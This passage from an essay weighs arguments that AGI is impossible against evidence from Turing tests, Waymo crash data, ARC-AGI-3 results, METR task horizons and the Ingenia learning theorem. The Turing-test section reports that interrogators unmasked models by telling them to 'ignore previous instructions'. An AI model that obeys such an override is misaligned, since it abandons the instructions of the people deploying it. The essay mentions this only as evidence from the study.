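A machine that fails at least 0.1% of the time would therefore have at most about a 5% chance of a clean record. After a clean record, the tester can be fairly confident that the true failure rate is below 0.1%, even without knowing how the machine works. Society treats people in much the same way. For example, examiners license surgeons after watching them operate, without requiring a mathematical model of how they work.

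The calculation assumes that the trials resemble the situations where people will later use the machine. Landgrebe and Smith would deny this for open environments, which is a good objection. But it repeats P2, applied to test data instead of training data, so P3 adds no independent obstacle. The same objection applies to licensing surgeons, which is one reason hospitals keep monitoring them after they qualify. Engineers can also monitor machines and retrain them when conditions change.

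Landgrebe and Smith say that machines can't converse as people do because nobody can build a model that predicts what will happen in a conversation. Rapaport raises the more basic question of why anybody would need to predict it. A person talking to a friend rarely knows what the friend will say next, but waits to hear it and then answers.

### Whether coping requires a will

Landgrebe and Smith also argue against machines on grounds that don't depend on what machines can predict. In *Where this is no will there is no way*, an interview by Thomson (2023), they defend the thesis that no machine will ever have anything like a human will. According to the interview's summary, the reason is mathematical, since AI always consists of algorithms and an algorithm isn't the sort of thing that can want anything. But a computer running an algorithm can do things that the algorithm in the abstract can't,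 such as beat someone at chess, so the argument doesn't settle whether a running machine could want something.

Suppose, though, that they are right and no machine will have a will. It is not obvious why this should stop one from coping. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, which treats intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, does hold that success implies some kind of objective. Without one, an agent's intelligence would have no observable consequences. But an objective can be as simple as a score. Landgrebe and Smith quote a formula of this type, which they attribute to the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It rates an agent $\pi$ by

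$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes $\mu$, so simpler environments count for more. An agent can score well without wanting the reward.

Landgrebe and Smith reject the formula as too weak to capture even the intelligence of insects. They argue that a fixed description of the environment can't represent a predator that follows its prey through changing surroundings, and that real rewards don't arrive in such a tidy sequence. They don't object that the formula leaves out the will. In the same paper they say that a machine as intelligent as an ant, with goals that people could set, would already be highly useful, so they seem to accept there that somebody else can supply the goals.

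They make a similar point about existing systems. According to the University at Buffalo's announcement of the book, every application of AI rests on human intentions. That may be so, but it concerns where the goals come from, and plenty of people spend their careers competently pursuing goals set by an employer.

A better case for the will starts from how open-ended coping is. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of minding children in a playground. Nobody could list everything a child-minder should watch for. One who is told to keep the children away from the road will also notice that a child is being left out of a game, and do something about it, because she cares how the children get on. A machine that cared about nothing might follow its instructions without achieving their purpose.

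This is a plausible account of how people do the job, but it doesn't show that caring is the only way to do it. Observers can check whether a machine notices the lonely child and helps. If machines always failed to do this, they would fail the coping branch, and their lack of a will might be part of the explanation. If a machine did it as reliably as a good child-minder, whether it had a will would still be an interesting question, but the answer wouldn't affect whether the machine could cope.

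Landgrebe and Smith sometimes draw this distinction themselves. In their book, they call the difference between intelligence and motivation, which the psychologist Steven Pinker stresses, "crucial". When Simon suggests that computers might one day outperform people at tasks involved in seeking power, they answer that seeking power requires a will, which computers can never have. They grant in the same passage that computers can outperform people at many tasks. On this view, the lack of a will is a reason to doubt that machines will set out to rule the world. It does not support C, the claim that an AGI is impossible.

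Elsewhere, Landgrebe and Smith seem to think a machine would need a will to be intelligent at all. In their response to the computer scientist Anders Søgaard, who imagines a machine with a radio and a camera learning what words refer to, they object that he has given the machine a will, "and therefore a consciousness", that moves it to understand the world. If intelligence requires a will and a will requires consciousness, performance could show that a machine was intelligent only with a further argument linking performance to consciousness. But neither branch of their definition mentions a will, and a machine that coped as well as people do would satisfy the second branch even if it had no will.

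## What machines built without emulation can do

Landgrebe and Smith name three abilities they think machines will lack: mastery of language, reliable driving on open roads, and intelligent behaviour in new situations. Engineers have now built machines that do well on tests of each. These machines rely on neural networks, and none emulates a brain. If they had all failed badly, that would have been some evidence for A2, so their results and the difficulty of the tests both matter.

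### Conversation

Rapaport quotes the book as calling mastery of language "both a necessary and a sufficient condition for AGI". The book also claims that machine learning could not produce such mastery, for lack of representative training data.

In the standard version of Turing's test, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then chooses which is the person. An interrogator who can't tell will choose the machine half the time. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes, played by 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. They included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could recognise an obvious machine. They then ran another 396 games, each a full fifteen minutes long, with other participants.

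| Machine | Time limit | How often interrogators took it for the person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with a persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without a persona | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-5 with a persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with a persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% |

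The persona was a set of written instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without it, the models were given only some background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, and they did much worse. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions of some kind. That seems right, but the difference still shows that these models couldn't work out for themselves how to pass for a person.

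A Finnish experiment removed most of this help. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that the human players received and let it write its own instructions. They added only that its answers should be about as long as the human's. The games were in Finnish, had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The researchers had predicted that the judges would spot the machine, but of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Because the sample is small, the 33 definite verdicts are compatible with judges who are right anywhere from about a third to about two thirds of the time.

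Interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the person 73% of the time, so its messages must differ from a person's in some way that they can detect. Someone who knew this could find the person 73% of the time by always rejecting the witness who seemed more human. GPT-4.5 therefore achieved performance parity, which is measured by how often interrogators take a witness for a person, but not behavioural equivalence. Jones and Bergen suggest that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines talk, and a machine can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does.

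Most interrogators were also rather gentle, making small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and testing knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing by an expert. He argues that there is no single Turing test, only many similar tests, and that a better question is whether a system passes many of them with many judges. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing mentioned five minutes in a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not as part of the criterion.

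Specialist judges can make the test harder. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers, where a language model used climbing slang fluently and got its facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. This result fits Landgrebe and Smith's emphasis on practical knowledge that people never write down, but it fits less well with the five-minute games, where questions about human experiences were among the least effective. Perhaps it takes another climber to tell a copied description of fear from one based on experience.

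Landgrebe and Smith could rightly object that an hour of chat is a long way from mastery of language, which would include being able to settle a family quarrel or negotiate a contract over several weeks. They classify ChatGPT as narrow AI on the grounds that it can respond only to prompts that pertain to its training material. But people have written about almost everything, so this restriction excludes much less than it seems to. The tests also count against their argument that a machine can't converse without a mathematical model that predicts conversations. Nobody has built such a model, yet machines can converse for an hour without the other person noticing anything wrong.

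### Driving

Counting crashes can show whether self-driving cars have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, which is Rapaport's standard, but it can't provide the mathematical proof of reliability that Landgrebe and Smith want.

In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, published a comparison of this kind in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. The researchers compared the cars' crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same places, on the same types of road and in similar vehicles. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that involved an injury, a suspected serious injury or an airbag going off. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, and the rate of those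 with a reported injury was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the eleven types of crash examined was significantly more common.

These figures are directly relevant to the problem of unrepresentative data, because a crash rate over millions of miles already reflects any new situations the cars met. Nobody has to estimate separately how common those situations were or how badly the cars handled them.

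It can't include disasters too rare to have happened yet. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, so one would expect about 0.7 deaths over 56.7 million miles of human driving, and about half the time there would be none:

$$e^{-0.68} \approx 0.51$$

By the earlier reasoning about clean test records, a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was below the human rate. So the study is good evidence about injuries but only weak evidence about deaths.

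Waymo employs the researchers, though the human crash data are public and the company must report its crashes to the regulator. Waymo also chooses where its cars drive, maps the streets in advance, and has remote staff who can give the cars guidance. Some of the human drivers in the comparison were drunk or exhausted, so a car that is safer than the average driver may still be less safe than a careful one. Landgrebe and Smith could add that choosing the streets makes the cars somewhat more like a driverless train on a closed track, which they don't count as an agent.

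A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 is better evidence for their view. It put out many of the city's traffic lights, and a number of Waymo's cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic until the company suspended the service. The cars were designed to treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but according to Waymo, many of them sent remote staff requests for confirmation, which created a backlog. Human drivers coped, though imperfectly. The situation was new to the fleet as a whole, and it affected many cars at once because they all ran the same software, so their mistakes weren't independent in the way that people's mostly are. Still, the cars failed by stopping, which annoyed a lot of people but did much less harm than driving on through the junctions might have done.

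### New situations

Landgrebe and Smith adopt Max Scheler's definition of intelligence, which requires responding suddenly and appropriately to a new situation, without trial and error. The situation must be untypical for both the species and the individual.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a test of roughly this ability, using simple video games, called environments, invented for the test. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nobody tells the player the rules or how to win. The player has to work these out by acting and watching what changes. Later levels of each game combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

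To make the games new, the designers treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. They also aimed for levels that a player making random moves would solve no more than once in 10,000 attempts. Of the 135 games, 110 are private, and the designers deliberately made these different from the public ones.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered a game for the test only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter with it. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, and not that a typical person solves them all. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so those who gave up don't count. A machine that takes $a$ actions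 on a level with baseline $h$ gets a score of

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap slightly above the human level. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline therefore earns 25%, and not finishing the level earns nothing. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last a third.

At the release in March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. A machine would get this score if it completed only the first level of every game and took about 3.7 times as many actions as a human. The first level is meant to be easy enough that a player can sometimes pass it by luck. The result looked like good support for Landgrebe and Smith, since the same models could write software and discuss any subject but made almost no progress in a small world whose rules they had to discover.

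This changed within six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9%, under different test conditions, for the model OpenAI released in September 2026. Under the more favourable conditions, and with the most reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that machines might solve the games but would need far more exploration than people.

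Probably no one, human or machine, solves these games without trial and error. People explore too, and the designers measure how many more actions first-time players need than someone who already knows the rules. If Scheler's definition rules out this kind of exploration, the human players weren't behaving intelligently either. A more sensible reading rules out only blind trial, and machines differ in this respect. The winner of an early competition on a few of the games, which scored 12.58%, used a neural network to predict which actions would change the picture and searched through as many possibilities as it could. Astra kept notes on what it had learned, recording the positions of objects, the rules that governed them and its unfinished plans in a shorthand it made up as it went along. One entry reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west".

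In a separate trial in which it could run code, Astra wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find a path, handle fighting, model the guards' patrols, and compare its predictions with what it saw. So it built its model of the game during play and corrected the model when its predictions failed. A person might learn the game in a similar way, though few would write programs to do it.

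Landgrebe and Smith have two good replies. One is that Astra may have practised on similar games. The private games are secret, but a developer could generate many lookalikes and train a model on them. The designers suspect that something like this happened with their earlier tests. When they gave one of those puzzles to Google's Gemini 3, they didn't explain which number stood for which colour, but the model matched them correctly in its reasoning. Nothing comparable has come to light about Astra, and practice with lookalikes wouldn't by itself reveal the rules of a new game. But it would make the situations less new, and Scheler's definition requires them to be new.

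The other reply is that each game is a logic system. Its rules are fixed, the same action in the same state always has the same result, and there is a definite way to win. ARC Prize makes a similar point, saying that the test lacks the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI. Landgrebe and Smith's argument was about complex systems, where the rules may change and there is no signal that a level is over. A machine that can discover fixed rules quickly might still do badly there. But Landgrebe and Smith can't give this reply and also say that machines are unable to deal with anything outside their training material, because working out the rules of an unfamiliar game is a clear case of doing so.

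### What the harness contributes

Astra's two scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. At each turn, a language model works only from the text the harness supplies, which doesn't automatically include its earlier reasoning. With the standard harness, only the notes the model writes down carry over to later turns. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long conversations to fit the space available.

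| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly matters with the Provider Adapter but matters a great deal with the standard harness, where Astra did worse with a little reasoning than with none.

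OpenAI had noticed the effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same two settings that the Provider Adapter uses. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because only the lower figure comes from the standard harness. Many people, including TNW itself, made this comparison in September. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement.

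The fair score to compare with people depends on the question being asked. The standard harness is better for comparing models, because it treats all companies' models alike. But the human players didn't have to write down before each move everything they wanted to remember, so in this respect their situation was more like Astra's with the Provider Adapter.

A harness can also contribute too much. Researchers at Duke University built one around Opus 4.6 after studying a few of the public games. It raised the model's score from 0.0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but the score in another game stayed at 0.0%. *ARC-AGI-3* reasonably concludes that much of the intelligence in such a system belongs to the people who designed the harness. The Provider Adapter differs because it supplies memory, not a strategy for the games.

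For A2 this distinction matters more than the choice between 62.7% and 99.9%. A machine built without emulating the brain may equally consist of a model and some software that stores its thoughts. The lower score does reveal a weakness, because a model that can solve nearly every game loses more than a third of the marks when it has to choose for itself what to write down. Someone who forgot everything she hadn't written down would also struggle, but most people don't live like that, and a machine meant to cope with the human world would have to remember what matters over months or years.

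The run that scored 99.9% matched people in the number of actions but not in cost. It cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. The coping branch doesn't mention cost, and prices may fall, but at present the machine would be an expensive replacement for a human player.

### Longer tasks

The games take people a few minutes, while much of what adults do takes days or longer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposed a way to measure this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and recorded which ones each AI system completed. They then fitted a curve that relates a system's chance of success to the time $t$ that the task takes a person. It can be written as

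$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ determines how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The number $h$ is the system's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. For the best model they tested in early 2025, it was a little under an hour, and it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later models have gone well beyond this.

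A steady rise of this kind is not what one would expect if everything except emulation were a short ladder. But success half the time is a low standard for most jobs. Suppose that $h$ is 60 minutes and $\beta$ is 1. The system will then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 15 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 36 seconds. A horizon of several weeks would sound like human competence, and yet on the same curve the system would be dependable only for much shorter jobs. (People aren't 99% reliable over several weeks either, so the comparison should be with how often they fail.)

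The tasks must also be ones a computer can score, and METR found that the systems did worse on messier tasks. Systems that do well on such tests can fall short on usefulness in other ways. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest model in the series, is intelligent but less useful in many ways than earlier models, though this is one user's impression.

### From separate abilities to general competence

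These results refute claims like A2 about particular abilities. It would have been wrong to say in 2022 that only an emulation of the brain could hold an hour's conversation without being identified as a machine, or drive a taxi through San Francisco with fewer injuries than human drivers cause. The results do not refute A2 itself, because none of the machines copes with the whole human world.

Landgrebe and Smith may answer that they never needed those narrower claims, since they allow for useful approximations. But engineers had no mathematical model of the abilities they have already reproduced, so the lack of one for conversation or traffic can't by itself explain why approximations would have to stop short of general competence.

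One possible reason is that a person has all these abilities at once and uses them together, whereas the conversation and driving results come from different machines. Matching humans on separate tests doesn't guarantee that a single machine could pass them all, or choose the right ability for a situation. A babysitter who smells gas has to stop the game, get the children out and explain to a frightened neighbour what is going on, all without being told that the task has changed. Machines that don't emulate the brain may fall short at combining abilities in this way, but Landgrebe and Smith would still have to show that only an emulation could do it.

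A fair test of the coping branch would give one machine the ordinary responsibilities of an adult for about a year and compare its failures with those of several adults. The machine would have to deal with broken appliances, official letters and other people's moods without being scored along the way. An hour of chat or an afternoon of puzzles is a poor substitute, even if the machine does better than most people.

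## Other impossibility arguments and the standard each one sets

Landgrebe and Smith rest their case against AGI on the need for models that, they say, nobody will ever have. The usual reply is that a machine needn't copy the brain to do what people do. This doesn't answer every argument that AGI is impossible, because although some require exactness of one kind or another, the most mathematical one requires almost none.

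### Learning to behave like a person

That argument comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They grant that human cognition is a form of computation, and therefore that AGI that behaves as people do is possible in principle. But they deny that anyone could find an algorithm for it by learning from examples in a realistic amount of time.

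They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who collects examples of human behaviour. Each example is a pair $(s, b)$, a situation and something a human did in it, with both written as strings of 0s and 1s. The examples come from a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$. For each situation $s$, $B_s$ is the set of behaviours that humans may display in it, and $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, human or not. Ingenia's computer has room for a program of length $K$ at most. The problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program within this limit whose algorithm $A$ does slightly better than guesswork on situations from $\mathcal{D}$:

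$$\Pr\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] - \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} \ge \epsilon(n)$$

Here $n$ is the length of a situation's description. The fraction is the success rate of a machine that picks behaviours at random, and $\epsilon(n)$ is the margin by which $A$ has to beat it. The margin can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $1/n$ or $1/n^3$. Ingenia's method only has to produce such a program with probability $\delta(n)$, which can be just as small.

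Suppose a situation takes 1,000 bits to describe, and a human might display 10 of every 1,000 possible behaviours. A random machine is then right 1% of the time. With a margin of $1/n$, a program that is right 1.1% of the time solves the problem, and the method needs to find such a program only once in a thousand attempts.

This standard is much weaker than behavioural equivalence, which requires a machine to respond as a person does in every situation. Here anything some human might do counts as a success, and the machine can behave inhumanly almost 99% of the time. Ingenia also gets data without errors or irrelevant details, a guarantee that a suitable program exists, and a free choice of methods, including ones nobody has invented yet.

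### The Ingenia theorem

According to the Ingenia theorem, AI-by-Learning is intractable. A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. For an input of size 100, an algorithm that takes $n^3$ steps needs a million steps, which take a millisecond at a billion steps per second. At the same speed, an algorithm that takes $2^n$ steps would need about 40 trillion years.

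The proof goes through another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. A computer receives samples $(x, y)$, where $x$ is a string of $n$ bits and $y$ is a single bit, along with a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of size at most $k$ always predicts $y$ correctly from $x$, or no program of that size is right with a probability above

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2^{\,n^{1-\delta}}}$$

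where $\delta$ is now just a constant between 0 and 1. The second term shrinks so fast that these programs are practically guessing. The computer has to find out which case it is in.

There is probably no fast way to do this, even though the two cases are very far apart. Trying every program of size $k$ would mean trying about $2^k$ of them. A much faster method is unlikely because *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022) proves that learning efficient programs is NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would yield fast methods for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as fitting a school's lessons into a timetable. Because the proof uses random choices, we must also assume that no fast randomised algorithm solves all of these problems (in symbols, $\text{NP} \not\subseteq \text{BPP}$) to conclude that learning is intractable. The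 Ingenia theorem therefore depends on an assumption that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

Van Rooij and colleagues then show that anyone who could solve AI-by-Learning could also solve Perfect-vs-Chance. Suppose that a fast learning method $\mathbb{M}$ exists.

1. Treat each $x$ as a situation and each $y$ as the behaviour that belongs to it, and give the samples to $\mathbb{M}$ with the size limit $K = k$.
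2. Run $\mathbb{M}$ many times and test every program it produces on fresh samples.
3. Keep the program with the best score. If it does noticeably better than a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that no program of that size beats chance.

If a perfect program exists, $\mathbb{M}$ will eventually produce a program that beats chance. With a success rate of one run in a hundred, for instance, the probability that 500 runs all fail is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. If no program of size $k$ beats chance, $\mathbb{M}$ can't produce one, and even the best score will look like chance. (The size limit matters because a much longer program might do well even then, for example by storing a table of answers.) The answer is almost certainly right in both cases, and the procedure is fast because it runs a fast method a moderate number of times. But Perfect-vs-Chance has no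 fast solution, so $\mathbb{M}$ can't exist.

Rapaport objects to Landgrebe and Smith that people are imperfect and a machine may be too, and Simon points out that an AGI need not be a replica of anyone. Neither point counts against the argument of van Rooij and colleagues, who have already conceded both. Their standard requires performance only just above chance, so there is very little room to lower it.

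### From the theorem to actual machines

They draw two conclusions about AI research. The first is that nobody is justified in calling AGI inevitable, because a search is guaranteed to succeed only if there is a tractable way to conduct it. This is a modest claim, since engineers can reasonably hope to succeed without a guarantee. The second is that any system engineers build in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which seems human in casual tests but makes errors in exponentially many situations.

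They add that building the mind in pieces won't help. If engineers could quickly model each ability and quickly combine the models, they could quickly model the whole mind, which the theorem rules out. If the theorem applied to real human behaviour, this would be the missing reason why success at conversation, driving and puzzles does not guarantee general competence.

Van Rooij and colleagues' claim that existing systems fail even the theorem's own low standard is hard to believe. There are 456,976 strings of four letters, and fewer than about 6,000 of them are English words, so a machine that typed four letters at random would produce a word at most about 1.3% of the time. It would almost never produce a sensible reply. Language models have kept up conversations for an hour or more with judges who couldn't tell them from people. These judges may not have been critical enough, but even a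 fairly uncritical judge would notice if a machine did little better than type at random.

A better defence is that the theorem concerns how the difficulty grows with $n$, so machines might manage short situations and fail at longer ones. This is consistent with the mathematics, but the theorem does not establish the length at which machines would begin to fail. Nothing proved so far rules out a length far beyond that of any situation in a human life.

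### Which distribution the proof is about

The most serious objection comes from a computer scientist, Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. He points out that $\mathcal{D}$ stands for two different things. When van Rooij and colleagues explain the problem, it is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, it is any distribution from which a computer can draw samples in a reasonable time. The difference is easiest to see if one sets out what they proved next to what they needed:

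$$\text{Proved: for every fast learner there is some } \mathcal{D} \text{ on which it fails}$$

$$\text{Needed: every fast learner fails on } \mathcal{D}_{\text{human}}$$

The fact that a problem is hard in general doesn't imply that every case of it is hard. Guerzhoy gives the example of deciding whether a logical formula can be true. This problem is NP-complete in general, but a computer can solve it quickly for formulas in which each clause has only two terms.

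It is also odd to call the learning of one particular distribution intractable, because complexity theory measures how hard it is to solve a whole family of cases with a single method. If some program captures human behaviour, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, then a very fast "learner" exists for that one case: it ignores the data and prints that program. Nobody knows which program to print, but not knowing the answer to one case doesn't make the case intractable in this sense.

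Guerzhoy supports his objection by arguing that the proof would also rule out tasks machines can already do. Nothing in the proof depends on the behaviour being human, so one could replace it with the correct labels for the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to test image recognition. The proof would then imply that no machine can learn to classify those pictures, which machines have been doing well since 2012. It would also imply that no machine can learn to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale of 0 to 255, which a beginner could program in a few minutes.

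This also undermines the claim that the theorem gives a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Van Rooij and colleagues made Ingenia's task easier by providing perfect data and setting a low standard, but harder by requiring a method that works for arbitrary data. They would have to show that the second change doesn't outweigh the first.

According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has stressed that the distributions in the proof aren't completely arbitrary, since a computer must be able to sample from them efficiently. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction is much too weak because it allows, for example, distributions in which people mostly utter gibberish. Real human behaviour is highly structured. Human chess moves obey the rules of chess, and the images people see contain edges, surfaces and objects.

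This structure matters because learners can have built-in assumptions about it, called inductive biases. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small pattern detectors to every part of a picture. This suits photographs, where an edge looks much the same on the left as on the right, but would be useless for arbitrary data. The proof's error is in the switch between distributions, and Guerzhoy does not attribute it to ignoring such biases. But anyone who wanted to repair the proof would have to show that no bias suits human behaviour well enough, which he thinks would be very difficult. They would also need a precise mathematical definition of "human-like".

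One possible repair to the argument appeals to the generality of human thought. Van Rooij and colleagues stress that people with pen and paper can compute anything a computer can. Perhaps, then, human behaviour includes patterns as hard to learn as any. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads, and if they write down the intermediate steps, a learner that sees those steps may have a much easier job. If someone hides the steps, the task may become impossible for an uninteresting reason. For example, if a person encrypts a message with a secret random key as long as the message, neither a machine nor another person can learn to predict the result from examples without the key. A person also has to find out which algorithm to carry out. If the instructions are part of the situation, the machine only needs to learn to follow instructions, much as a universal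 Turing machine does.

Guerzhoy does not claim the opposite of the theorem. He hasn't shown that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

The journal that published the original paper also published Guerzhoy's reply in 2026. Van Rooij and Guest have kept to their conclusion, though some statements of the theorem are more guarded than the abstract. The online journal Neerlandistiek (2024) reports a talk in which van Rooij presented the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". If this means that extra assumptions about the models might make learning tractable, it comes close to Guerzhoy's point about inductive biases, but it doesn't answer his main objection, which is about the data.

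When Radboud University announced a 2026 article of theirs on combining psychology with AI, Guest distinguished predicting what people do from explaining it, and van Rooij warned researchers against treating AI as a "cheat code" for science. This criticism doesn't depend on the theorem, because even a machine that predicted people perfectly might teach psychologists nothing about how people think.

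Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an objection from evolution. Physical processes on Earth have produced organisms that use language. If producing such organisms is intractable, either the usual assumptions of complexity theory are wrong or something exponentially unlikely happened. This is a good reply to the sweeping claim in the 2024 abstract that creating human-level cognition is intractable. It works less well against AI-by-Learning, because evolution didn't have to imitate a given set of examples.

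Children are a closer parallel because, if cognition is computation, a child is a computational system that learns within a few years, partly from examples, to behave like a human being. Her brain evolved to learn this, so her success doesn't show that a blank learner could. But what evolution gave her is an inductive bias, and the theorem gives no reason to think that engineers can't find one that works.

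### Human-like behaviour and human-level performance

In their abstract, van Rooij and colleagues claim the result for "human(-like or -level) cognition", without distinguishing the two. Their formal problem is about likeness, since $A$ succeeds when it does something that humans may do. The theorem might therefore seem not to apply to a machine that performs at human level but behaves unlike a human.

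Whether this is right depends on how finely one describes behaviour. If a behaviour is an exact sequence of muscle movements, a dishwashing robot on wheels will never behave as a human does, however well it washes. But if a behaviour is an outcome, such as a clean plate on the rack, a robot that does the job as well as people will mostly do what people do. Likewise, a machine that adds correctly gives an answer that people often give, even if it uses a method nobody has ever used. On the coarser description, human-level performance would usually meet the theorem's low standard easily. So if the theorem did rule out human-like behaviour in this weak sense, it would rule out most human-level performance too.

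One can also state the theorem in terms of performance by replacing $B_s$ in the definition with $G_s$, the set of good responses to a situation, whoever might give them. The same proof applies because it doesn't depend on the behaviour being human, and it remains open to Guerzhoy's objection for the same reason. The distinction between likeness and performance, which was useful against A2, therefore makes little difference to this argument.

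Ingenia may use any method, but the method has only samples to work with. AlphaGo Zero learned instead from the results of its own games, and a theorem about samples doesn't directly limit what a machine can learn that way. Ruling out human-level performance by this route too would require a separate proof.

### What mathematicians can see

An older argument also concerns results and sets a much higher standard. In 1931 Kurt Gödel studied formal systems, in which one derives theorems from axioms by fixed rules. Suppose such a system $F$ is consistent, contains enough arithmetic and has axioms that a computer could list. Gödel showed how to construct a true statement about numbers, $G_F$, that has no proof in $F$. Roughly, $G_F$ is true exactly when $F$ doesn't prove it.

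The philosopher John Lucas in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, concluded that no machine can match human mathematicians. They supposed that a machine could establish every mathematical truth that people can. Everything it established would be a theorem of some formal system $F$. If $F$ is consistent, the machine can never establish the Gödel sentence $G_F$. But a mathematician who understood $F$ could see that $G_F$ is true, so she would know a mathematical truth that the machine could not establish.

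Critics usually reply that she can see no such thing. What Gödel's reasoning gives her is the conditional

$$\text{if } F \text{ is consistent, then } G_F$$

and $F$ can prove this conditional too. To go further she would have to know that $F$ is consistent. That may be clear for a few simple axioms about whole numbers, but this $F$ would contain everything that human mathematicians can establish, and nobody knows how to check such a system. Excellent logicians have been wrong about much simpler ones. Gottlob Frege spent years on a system for deriving arithmetic from logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that it contained a contradiction.

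Even if Lucas and Penrose were right about $G_F$, their standard is so strict that a machine would fail it by missing a single truth within human reach, even if it proved more theorems than all living mathematicians together. People have blind spots too. C. H. Whiteley replied that Lucas can't consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", though anyone else can see that it is true. The argument no longer applies if a machine only has to prove about as much as good mathematicians do, with no more mistakes. The exactness it requires is in the machine's results and has nothing to do with copying a brain.

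As Guerzhoy notes in his survey, Penrose allows that cognition may be a computational process in some sense, but not one that a Turing machine could carry out. If so, a different kind of device that used the same physics as the brain might still match human mathematicians.

### Relevance, bodies and everyday skill

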